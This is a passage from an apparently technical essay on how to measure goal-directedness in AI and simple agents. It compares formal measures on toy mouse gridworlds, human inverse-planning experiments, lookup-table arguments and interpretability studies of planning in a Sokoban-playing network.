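Each added world distinguishes the seeker from a policy that had looked the same. The right-goer still scores 1 toward the right-hand square in the first two columns. To test whether the square is its goal, the experimenter could start it to the right of the square, so that it has to step left to get there. The permeable wall in CoinRun uses the same idea.

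The score depends on the weights. If the cheese is on the left in only a tenth of the cases, the right-goer scores 0.53 toward the cheese instead of 0. The formula also doesn't account for lack of skill. A mouse that wants the cheese but has never learned to use a door would get the same 0.08 as the reflex mouse. The experimenter would have to test separately whether the mouse can use a door, for example by putting the cheese in plain view just beyond one.

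## How people judge goals: inverse planning as a benchmark

A measure of goal-directedness should reproduce certain judgements, such as that a falling stone has no goal. These come mostly from the intuitions of a few philosophers and computer scientists, but psychologists have collected similar judgements from larger groups of people since the 1940s.

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. Viewers typically described a story in which the shapes chased and fought each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) note that such films give adults a strong impression of agency even when experimenters ask them not to interpret the shapes as having minds.

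Infants also expect moving shapes to behave efficiently. In a 1995 study by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, one-year-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight path, which suggests that the jump surprised them. Liu and Spelke (2016) write that by age five, children explain actions by assuming that people plan to get the most for the least effort, but that the origins of this ability are still an open question.

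### Running a planner in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned the expectation of efficiency into a calculation, which they had outlined earlier in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They assume that an observer has a mental model of planning, which gives the probability of each action for each possible goal. Bayes' rule then runs the model in reverse:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

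The planner is a Boltzmann policy in an MDP, with the weaknesses described earlier. Until the agent reaches its goal, moving straight or standing still costs 1 and moving diagonally costs $\sqrt{2}$.

For example, suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two goals, A at the top right and B at the bottom right. Going through the gap is three steps shorter than going around the wall if the goal is B, but one step longer if the goal is A. Treat the route as a single choice and let $\beta = 2$. An agent that wants B goes around the wall with probability $1/(1+e^6) \approx 0.0025$, and one that wants A does so with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. If the goals were equally likely at first, seeing the agent go around raises the probability of A to 0.997. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go around it for either goal and the probability of A would stay at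 0.5, so the inference depends on a route that the agent didn't take.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched animations of a dot moving through a 17 by 9 grid with a wall and three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale.

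The researchers compared the ratings with four models:

- the agent has one fixed goal
- the agent's goal can change after any step
- the agent has a fixed goal but may visit a subgoal on the way
- the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved toward, whatever it did before

The last model is a simple heuristic based on motion. It is the second model taken to its extreme, with a goal that can change completely at every step.

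In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the whole path and judged which goal the agent had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw up to four paths of one agent and predicted which of two paths it would take from a new starting square. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average ratings. The correlations are cross-validated, so a model gained no advantage just by having more adjustable parameters.

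| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The wall with the gap shows why the model with changing goals did best in the first experiment. When the agent had gone around such a wall and its latest steps suited A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The best-fitting model had $\beta = 2$ and a 0.25 chance of a new goal after each step. If the new goal is equally likely to be A or B, the probability of A in the example above falls from 0.997 to 0.66 after four ambiguous steps, which is also about two to one. If the agent then takes a step that is 18 times as likely under B, the probability of B rises to 0.92, and people did switch to B at once. With a fixed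 goal, the observer would still give A a probability of 0.95.

A high correlation with human judgement, such as the heuristic's 0.96, is weak evidence for a model unless the experiment includes cases in which simpler models fail. All four models made similar predictions for most of the animations, because an agent that walks straight toward something reveals its goal with every step. The heuristic's large errors all occurred in animations where the wall had a gap, shortly after the agent had passed the wall.

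In the third experiment, people expected the agent to detour through a square if its earlier paths had made detours through that square without walls to explain them. Their expectation was stronger when the detour was longer, and it grew with each new path through the square. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goals model treated each detour as a change of goal, so past detours gave it no basis for predicting another.

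Baker and colleagues also calculated the probability of the agents' paths under each model, without using the participants' ratings. The changing-goals model did best in the first two experiments and the subgoals model in the third, and these models also best matched people's ratings. The rest of the ranking differed between the two measures. In the first experiment, the heuristic came second at predicting ratings but last at predicting paths, with a log-likelihood of −778.5 compared with −641.9 for the changing-goals model.

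### Goals that are not in the scene

The maze models assume that the agent can see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In one of its gridworlds, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck and around a building to look at a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought that the Mexican truck was probably in the second spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. A measure whose candidate goals were the two trucks in the scene would count his walk around the building as a series of mistakes.

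The model treats the student as a planner in a POMDP and infers his beliefs and desires together, since either can explain the same walk. Sixteen participants rated both in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see where three food carts were and inferred their locations from how the agent searched. The researchers also tested three alternative models. One assumes that the agent knows where everything is, another that walking takes no effort, and the third predicts ratings directly from features of the agent's motion.

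| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion features | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion features predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, but they needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model's correlation of 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 73 scenarios belong to seven types and the model captured little beyond the differences between types. After controlling for type, its predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.07). For beliefs, it did explain some of the variation within types.

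*Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* calls the model successful, at least in constrained environments with few possible desires and beliefs. It adds that observers can draw different conclusions about the same person. A benchmark based on average ratings hides these differences.

### Planners that stop early, bodies and language models

People also recognise goals behind failed plans. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed modelling an agent as a planner with limited search that plans part of the way, acts and then plans again. Suppose a mouse that can't see far ahead walks five steps into a dead end because the cheese is just behind the end wall. Under an epsilon-greedy model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four possible moves, all five steps are errors with probability 1/30 each, so their log-likelihood is $5 \ln(1/30) \approx -17.0$, far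 worse than the −6.9 of random guessing. If the model includes the mouse's search limit, each step has probability 0.9 and the log-likelihood is −0.5, which makes the same walk good evidence of a goal.

Later work tested judgments about bodies rather than dots. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants saw pictures of hands picking up toy blocks. On some trials they judged which of two final arrangements the person was trying to build, and on others which of two first moves had led to a given arrangement. The paper's model, GenEA, simulates a body with two arms and the physics of the blocks. It can find plans that use gravity, such as pulling out one block so that those on top of it fall into place. The probability of a whole plan falls exponentially with the effort it takes, measured as kinetic energy.

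GenEA's correlation with people's choices was 0.88. It was 0.93 in a second experiment, on whether a person would use one hand or two, and 0.91 in a third, on how hard an obstacle course would be. GenEA also predicted which questions people would take longer to answer. It matched people better than a planner without physics did, which shows that people take falling and toppling blocks into account. Shah and colleagues report that it also matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5, which can interpret images. This comparison covers one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and a few sets of prompts.

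*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning and tests the result on 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment for an object. It reports higher overall accuracy than other text-based systems, including GPT-4 on its own. One reason to use a language model is to come up with the possible goals. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests skip this step, which people must carry out before they can compare goals. In the mazes, the experimenters marked the three possible goals with letters, and in the work of Orseau and colleagues, the four balloons are the possible goals given to the program.

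### Which goal, or whether there is one

These experiments show that people's judgements about which goal an agent has are close to those of a Bayesian model that assumes the agent plans roughly rationally. They provide much less evidence about how people decide whether something has a goal at all, because the instructions usually state or imply that it does. In the first maze experiment, the researchers told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving toward a different goal. Shah and colleagues asked, "What was the goal?", which also implies that there was one.

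The answer format also assumes that the agent has a goal. Baker and colleagues rescaled each participant's three ratings to add up to 1. A participant who watched a random walker could only have spread the ratings evenly, which is also the right answer for an agent that is clearly going somewhere but hasn't reached the fork yet. The data therefore can't distinguish an agent with no goal from one whose goal is still unclear.

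Baker and colleagues (2017) left out five of the 78 scenarios in their food-truck experiment for a similar reason. They analysed only the other 73 because these five were inconsistent with a rational agent. This was reasonable for a study of how people explain rational agents, but the five scenarios would have been among the most useful for a study of goal-directedness. A good measure should give them lower scores, and the human ratings would have shown whether people agree.

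Baker and colleagues recognised the problem in 2009 and described a two-level model. The upper level selects a kind of explanation: intentional action, the motion of an inanimate object, or that of a living thing without intentions. The lower level selects a specific explanation of that kind, such as a particular goal. The comparison of agents and devices has the same structure, but with two kinds of explanation instead of three.

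In such a model, the judgment also depends on what observers believe before they see any movement. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people who doubt that a system's behaviour is intentional are less likely to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with thinking about minds became active for human partners but not for artificial ones.

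Such beliefs can have a large effect. Assuming even prior odds, the method of Orseau and colleagues gives a probability of 0.08 that the randomly moving triangle is an agent. An observer who was already 99% sure it was an agent, perhaps because someone had called it an alien, would arrive at 0.89 from the same evidence.

### Judgements of animacy and chasing

Another line of research asks whether a moving shape seems alive or seems to be pursuing something. Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed people a single moving dot that changed speed and direction, and larger changes made the dot seem more alive. Seeming alive isn't quite the same as seeming goal-directed. In a gridworld, every step has the same length, so only the turns would matter, and a triangle moving at random turns more often than one heading straight for a balloon. If people's ratings depended only on turns, they would rate the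 random triangle as more alive, while a goal-directedness score would rank it lower.

Gao, Newman and Scholl studied how people perceive chasing in 2009. Their displays contained several moving discs, one of which (the "wolf") might be pursuing another (the "sheep"). They varied how far the wolf's direction could deviate from a straight line to the sheep. People easily saw the chase when the deviation was small but missed it when the deviation was large, even though the wolf was still getting closer to the sheep.

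This design has an advantage over ratings because the experimenter knows which disc is chasing, so there is a right answer. It also shows a limit of human judgement as a standard, since a formal measure could correctly detect a wolf that people overlook. People can also see goals where there are none, as viewers did with the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film.

### An experiment that would test the measures

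Orseau and colleagues suggested a comparison with human judgement, but nobody seems to have published one for their method or any other formal measure. The materials already exist. An experimenter could show people films of the triangle without calling it an alien or an agent, and ask how likely it is that the triangle is trying to reach something. The possible answers would have to include "not at all". Separate groups could rate how alive the triangle seems and name its goal, if they think it has one.

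The six published trajectories would be too few. If a measure had a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings of six films, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.98. With 60 films, which the experimenter could get by showing each kind of behaviour in ten different mazes, it would run from 0.69 to 0.88. Some films should appear twice, the second time rotated, to measure how consistent people are, because no measure can be expected to predict ratings better than the same people's earlier answers do. Inconsistency may be a real problem. Shah and colleagues repeated some of their block arrangements in different colours and excluded 23 of their 83 participants because their answers changed sides.

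The most useful films would be ones where the measures disagree with each other or with a simple cue. For example, the slow route to the blue balloon gets a higher agent probability than the direct route to the magenta one. People might be more confident about the direct route, or they might answer differently when asked how sure they are that there is a goal and how well the triangle pursues it. A triangle that moves straight down onto a balloon would test the falling-stone problem, especially if a second film showed the same movement with the balloon somewhere else. The experimenter should also compare every measure with simple rules, such as counting turns or checking whether the triangle ends at a balloon, because a heuristic did so well in the mazes.

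The wall follower could be used to test more specifically whether people stop seeing a goal once they know the rule behind the behaviour. The experimenter could tell only half of the participants that the triangle turns right whenever there is a wall in front of it. If those participants gave much lower ratings than the others, that would support the idea that people compare a goal with a rival explanation and abandon the goal when the rival is simpler. If the ratings were the same, people would be judging the movement in some other way, and a measure based on comparing explanations would not be a model of their intuition, even if its results happened to match their ratings.

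## Lookup tables and internal search

People may stop seeing movement as goal-directed once they know the rule behind it, as with the wall follower. A lookup table is the extreme case because it consists only of rules, one for each situation, yet it can make the same moves as a planner that works out a route to its goal.

### The argument

1. In a finite world, a table can store the move that a planner would make in every situation, so the table and the planner have the same policy.
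2. A behavioural measure uses only the policy, or a record of its moves, and a description of the world.
3. The measure therefore gives the table and the planner the same score.
4. The planner has a goal and the table doesn't.

A lookup table can reproduce the planner's policy exactly, and if the planner chooses at random between equally good moves, the table can store the probabilities. The agent-versus-device posterior, maximum-entropy goal-directedness and the comparison of sparse rewards with random policies depend only on the policy, so they give the table and the planner the same score. Anyone who thinks the two differ in goal-directedness therefore has to conclude that these measures are wrong about at least one of them. Kenton and colleagues' causal test doesn't settle the matter, because it evaluates a frozen policy together with the process that produced it, and training could fill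 in a table.

The philosopher Ned Block published the best-known version of the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. After each human message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

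Block's machine is possible only in principle. Even if only two characters were sensible at each point in a 10,000-character conversation, the list would need $2^{10{,}000}$ entries, or about $10^{3010}$.

A gridworld version can be small enough to build. The table below counts the situations in which a mouse needs a stored move to reach its goal. In the last row, every square except the start and the goal can be either wall or floor. (Some of these layouts cut the mouse off from the goal, so the last row is an upper limit.)

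| What can vary | 8 by 8 grid | 16 by 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 63 | 255 |
| The start and the goal | 4,032 | 65,280 |
| The start, the goal and the walls | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{81}$ |

With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so a table for every start and goal on the open 8 by 8 grid takes about a kilobyte. Doubling the side of the grid makes the table 16 times larger. If the walls can vary too, every extra square doubles the number of layouts, and no computer could store the full table even for the 8 by 8 grid.

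### Useful descriptions and inner processes

One response is to reject the fourth step and accept that the table is as much an agent as the planner. On this view, agency depends on which description is most useful for predicting a system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays at a high level even without tree search, the part of the program that tries out sequences of moves and replies. If "it is trying to win at Go" is the best short description of the network, it is also the best short description of a table that stores the network's moves.

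On this view, the size of the table matters. In the mouse world, a table has two entries, so listing them is about as easy as naming the goal, and the mouse is a borderline case like the thermostat. Listing 4,032 entries is much harder.

The other response is that the inner process matters because it governs behaviour in new situations. A perturbation test can check this, for example by adding a wall and seeing whether a mouse with the kilobyte table keeps bumping into it. Block makes the stronger claim that his machine lacks intelligence even though its list covers every conversation it could have, and no behavioural experiment can test that.

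### What compression implies

An 8 by 8 grid allows so many combinations of start, goal and walls that a table with a trillion entries would cover only one in 19 billion of them. If a system finds the goal in most of a random sample of these combinations, it can't be relying on a stored answer for each one and must be computing its moves from something much shorter than a full table.

A short program doesn't have to search. On the open grid, one rule replaces all 4,032 entries in the lookup table: if the goal is in another row, move up or down toward that row, and otherwise move sideways toward the goal. This rule always gives an optimal move without considering any routes, but it fails when a wall is in the way. A program that searches outward from the goal, square by square, until it reaches the mouse handles every layout and is still only a few lines long.

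The rule is also a stronger alternative to the goal than the table is. The Solomonoff prior favours short programs, so it gives the rule far more weight than the literal table, whose weight of about $2^{-8064}$ hardly affects the comparison. The observer would favour the rule or the goal even if the system really contained the table, because the weights depend on how compactly an observer can describe the moves, not on what produces them.

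### Competence and world models

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that an observer can recover a model of the environment from any policy that is competent at enough goals. This includes a policy stored as a lookup table, even though a table doesn't seem to have the model that a planner needs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends the theorem.

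The proof works by offering the policy bets. Suppose a mouse lives in an icy corridor where a step succeeds three times in four, and an observer who doesn't know this can give the mouse goals and watch its moves. The observer gives it a choice between two goals:

- try to step left now, and then succeed in at most $k$ of the next 20 attempts to step right from the middle square
- try to step right now, and then succeed in more than $k$ of those attempts

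The mouse can't influence the ice, so its only real decision is the first move, which chooses one of the bets. The chance of at most 14 successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most 15 is 0.59. A mouse that always takes the better bet therefore steps right for every $k$ up to 14 and left from 15 onward. The observer concludes from this switch that the success rate is about 14/20 or 15/20. Repeating this for other squares and moves gives the whole transition rule.

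The original theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, fully visible world in which the system can get from any state to any other. Cifuentes extends the result to policies that choose at random, provided they achieve each goal more than half as often as the best possible policy would. A policy that chose between the bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. With 100 attempts on the ice and a policy that is at least 80% as successful as the best one, the error in the estimate is at most 0.08.

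The extension to partly hidden worlds surprisingly covers a world in which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so a mouse can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no time limit, so a mouse that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts. It only has to get the first bet right. If the goals referred to what the mouse sees, the theorem would fail in such a world, because the mouse could do as well as possible without knowing anything about the transitions.

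The theorem also applies to lookup tables, since its proof uses only the policy's choices. A table with the right bets contains the success rate of moves on the ice, and anyone can read that rate from the entries where the choice switches. The person or process that filled in the table needed that information, which fits Block's view that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

Such a table would be enormous. A corridor of three squares with two moves has six combinations of square and move. A basic goal picks any set of these and requires one of them to happen now, next or eventually, which gives $3 \times 2^6 = 192$ basic goals and 36,864 sequences of two. A general goal joins any number of sequences with "or", so sequences of two alone give $2^{36{,}864}$ general goals, although many mean the same thing. Cifuentes also proves that, for deterministic policies, goals that join only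 two sequences are enough, which leaves about 680 million goals for sequences of two.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the system searches. A mouse can make the right bets about the ice using only a stored threshold for each number of attempts. A system may not use a model when it chooses, even if an observer can extract one from its choices.

A system can also have an explicit model without depending on its accuracy. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two reinforcement learning methods that learn to predict how their environment will respond to their actions. The tasks were three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Both methods could earn high rewards while their predictions were inaccurate even a few steps ahead. When the systems learned from images, it took at most 30 steps,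 or 0.6 seconds, for their predictions for the pole to drift away from what actually happened.

The researchers suggest that the systems may have found task-specific shortcuts, or that other parts of the networks compensated for the poor predictions. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence that a system's model is responsible for it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns policies competent at many goals.

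### Learned planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence about what happens inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 area with four boxes and four targets. Even without walls, the boxes, targets and player can be placed in $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ ways. A table listing a move for each placement would take about 6 terabytes, while the network has 1.29 million parameters, or about 5 megabytes at 32 bits each.

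Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in 2019. The network's activations form a stack of grids, called channels, each with one value per square of the board. The network updates them three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning it received no model of the game and no planning procedure.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict which way a box would next move from each square. The probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

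The researchers then changed the activations to make the probe predict a different direction. The box went in the new direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 83% of the time. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously get a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening.

Letting the network process the opening position six more times before moving also raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. Without these extra steps, it sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. The extra steps removed about 75% of these circles. In a version of the game that penalized waiting less than moving, the network learned to wait instead of circling. Both results suggest that the circles gave it time to compute.

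Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They found the plans with probes that used only the activations at a single square. As the plans developed, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the network replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. The evidence for how the plans developed consists largely of examples.

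To test whether the plans had an influence, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short route. They added the probe's vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

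| Layer of the network | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The difference is large for the player's route but less clear for the box's route in the first layer, where results with random vectors also varied a lot.

These results show that the network has plans and acts on them, but not that it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not search, because they found no representation of how good each plan was and because the benefit of extra time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program must examine.

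A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), made search more plausible by showing that plans can be read directly from 59 of the network's 96 channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network's weights extend each route by a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take over. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other separately trained networks.

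They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. This conclusion depends on treating a route's strength as an evaluation of the route. Strength decides which route the network chooses, but it doesn't match the training reward, which includes a penalty for every step. The network prefers short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

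### Telling planning from recall

The changed-world tests in earlier sections don't rule out recall when the worlds are tiny. With the cheese on the left or right, and with or without the glass, there are only four situations, so a table with four entries would get a perfect score. If the experimenter draws worlds at random from far more variants than any system could store, good performance rules out a literal table, but it doesn't distinguish search from a rule that works in most of the variants.

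Another test is to give the system extra time before it answers. A system that searches should improve on hard problems, while a plain table gives the same answer however long it waits. Improvement is evidence of computation, though a larger table could imitate it by storing a separate answer for each waiting time. By the first step of the argument, for any purely behavioural test there is some table that can pass it.

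The most direct measurement is to edit the system's expectations about a distant square and see whether its next move changes. Blocking a route ten steps ahead can change a planner's first step, whereas editing one entry in a lookup table changes only the move in that situation. Bush and colleagues' main experiment comes close, but it also pushed the network toward the start of the long route, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distant squares. The 2025 finding that negative values spread back along a route is more specific evidence.

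*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist, using Bush and colleagues' concepts, for planning in trained networks. Some items, such as activations that predict moves several steps ahead, could also come from stored routes. Others, such as gradually improving a plan during computation and revising it when its route is blocked, have no counterpart in a lookup table.

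The Sokoban work also supports the claim that knowing a network's inner process helps to predict its behaviour in new situations. With probes replacing its final layers, the network solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were larger, however much time it had. By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues knew which weights extend a route, and when they multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. They also used the finding about short routes to make the network take the longer of two paths, although an observer who had watched it only on ordinary levels would probably have thought it was trying to save steps.

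## The same policies under every measure

The five mouse-world policies are simple enough to score by hand under every measure, so the reader can see in the arithmetic why the measures disagree in each case.

The agent probabilities in the table come from ten trials, five with the cheese on each side. They assume even prior odds and a device that can learn a separate response to each side. The 80% seeker gets the cheese four times out of five on each side, and the random mover gets it three times on one side and twice on the other. The capability score comes from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* and assumes the mouse sees perfectly. The top row's 0.69 for the seeker and 0.19 for the 80% seeker were published by MacDermott and colleagues. The other figures are new calculations from the published definitions.

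| Measure | Seeker | 80% seeker | Right-goer | Random mover | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| MEG toward the final square | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| MEG toward any goal about the cheese's position and the final square | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Probability of an agent, cheese as the only goal | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
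| Probability of an agent, cheese or the right-hand square as the goal | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| How often random rewards produce the policy, compared with random choice | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Capability score | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Causal test, policy fixed | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

### Why the rows disagree

The right-goer's scores range from 0 to the maximum, depending on which goals the researcher allows. If cheese is the only candidate goal, the right-goer is almost certainly a device. If the right-hand square is an equally likely candidate, the probability that the right-goer is an agent rises to 0.62.

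Adding a second goal to the list lowers the seeker's probability in the Bayesian comparison from 0.77 to 0.62, because half of the prior now belongs to a goal that the seeker doesn't have. Each of the four deterministic policies now pursues one of the two goals or its opposite, so all four get 0.62. The 80% seeker gets only 0.52, which is less than the random mover. Two goals are enough to make the comparison useless in such a small world. MEG takes the best-fitting goal without a penalty, so the seeker keeps its 0.69 when the list grows, but the right-goer then scores just as high.

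The avoider's scores differ because MEG and the Bayesian comparison give credit for consistent failure, while the capability score counts it as negative.

The 80% seeker scores low on MEG and fairly high on the Bayesian comparison because its MEG stays at 0.19 however long the observer watches, while the posterior probability that it is an agent grows with the evidence. If the mouse keeps succeeding 80% of the time on each side, that probability rises from 0.65 after ten trials to 0.84 after 100.

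The random mover's 0.56 is the least sensible figure in the table, and more data makes it worse. If the mouse gets the cheese exactly half the time on each side, the probability that it is an agent reaches 0.80 after 100 trials. This happens because a cheese-seeker that errs half the time is a random mover, and the agent model describes it with a single error rate, while the device model has two sets of probabilities that must be learned. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, the random triangle got only 0.08. The number of optimal moves there varies from square to square, so no single error rate produces random movement. The best-fitting rate was about 0.6.

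As with the triangle, the fix is to add a third hypothesis, that the policy chooses at random, with the same prior as the other two. The random mover's probability of being an agent then falls to 0.22 after ten trials and 0.11 after 100, while the seeker's is still 0.76 after ten. MEG doesn't need this fix because random choice is already its baseline.

Xu and Rivera's comparison of random rewards with random policies can't distinguish the mice. If each combination of cheese position and final square has its own random reward, each of the four deterministic policies is optimal a quarter of the time, and random choice also produces each one a quarter of the time. Their sampling method generates only deterministic policies, so it gives no score to the random mover or the 80% seeker.

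The causal test of Kenton and colleagues depends on what the mouse would do if its moves had different consequences, which the table leaves out. A seeker that learned to step away from the cheese on the reversing floor would count as an agent, and so would an avoider that learned to step toward it. The test would label getting the cheese as the utility in both cases, because it checks only whether the mouse responds, not which result it prefers. A right-goer that relearned would also be an agent, with its final square as the utility. A mouse that moved at random on every floor would not be an agent.

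### The wall follower, the rock and the thermostat

The intuitive verdicts on three other systems are harder to reproduce than those on the seeker and the random mover.

| System | Intuitive verdict | Agent versus device | MEG | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Has a goal | Agent, 0.77 | Maximum | Agent only if it relearns |
| Random mover | No goal | 0.56, or 0.22 with a coin-tossing rival | 0 | Not an agent |
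| Wall follower | No goal, once the rule is known | Almost certainly a device | Low | Not an agent |
| Rock in a pipe | No goal | 0.5 or 0.83, depending on the goals | Maximum, unless the pipe varies | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Borderline | 0.5 to 0.77, depending on the devices | Maximum | Not an agent without its designers |

The wall follower is the Bayesian comparison's clearest success. MEG also gives it a low score if the goal is not to bump into walls. Beside a wall, three of the four possible moves avoid a collision, so a policy pursuing that goal would make the triangle's actual move with a probability of about a third. The score is then $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ per move, about a fifth of the maximum of 1.39. However, a free search over utility functions could give a misleading result if the episode ends before the triangle reaches a corner, because its path is then also the only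 shortest route to the far end of the wall.

The rock in the pipe is a problem for both likelihood-based measures. Suppose the rock could have had any of ten sizes, one of which blocks the pipe, and blocking this pipe is the only candidate goal. The observed size has a probability of 1/2 under the agent explanation, after averaging over error rates, and 1/10 under the device explanation, so the probability that the rock is an agent is 0.83. Measuring the same rock ten times and treating the results as ten separate choices would raise this to 0.9999, although the repeated measurements add no information. If the observer considers ten equally likely goals, one for each width of pipe, a single measurement leaves the probability at 1/2.

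MEG gives the rock the maximum score for a choice among ten sizes, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the pipe's width varies and all ten widths are equally common, the rock fits one time in ten, as a random size would, and the score falls to 0. The causal test finds that the rock is not goal-directed, as intuition suggests, even if the researcher hasn't thought to vary the pipe, because its procedure includes such changes.

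Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, citing Dennett, who called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. But their formula gives a working thermostat a probability of 0.77 of being an agent after ten readings and 0.96 after 100. These are the seeker's values in the mouse world, because the two problems have the same structure. The room being too cold or too warm corresponds to the cheese being on the left or right, and switching the heater on or off corresponds to a step.

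The formula favours the agent explanation only because the device explanation has more probabilities to estimate. Suppose each device is one of the four possible tables, with a single error rate for both temperatures, and the candidate goals are "keep the room at the set temperature" and "keep the heater on". Each goal covers two of the tables, the one that serves it and the one with every action reversed, so the agents and the devices make the same predictions. The probability of the agent explanation then stays at 1/2 whatever the thermostat does and however long the observer watches.

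Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat by imagining that someone changes the heater so it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, so it isn't an agent by their definition. Designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. MEG gives the thermostat the maximum score because MEG doesn't compare the goal-based explanation of its behavior with one made of simple rules.

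No measure gets all five verdicts right without help from the researcher. The causal test rejects the random mover, the wall follower and the rock, but it also rejects a seeker that has stopped learning, even though most people would probably say that seeker is trying to get the cheese.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure can be objective, starting from Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified whenever it helps to predict behaviour. On this view, several interpretations can be equally valid in different contexts, and none of them is the system's real goal. Treating the score as a property of the system then brings back the hidden inner goal that Dennett's account was meant to avoid. They support this with four variations on the mouse world, showing that the formal definitions give odd results or no result.

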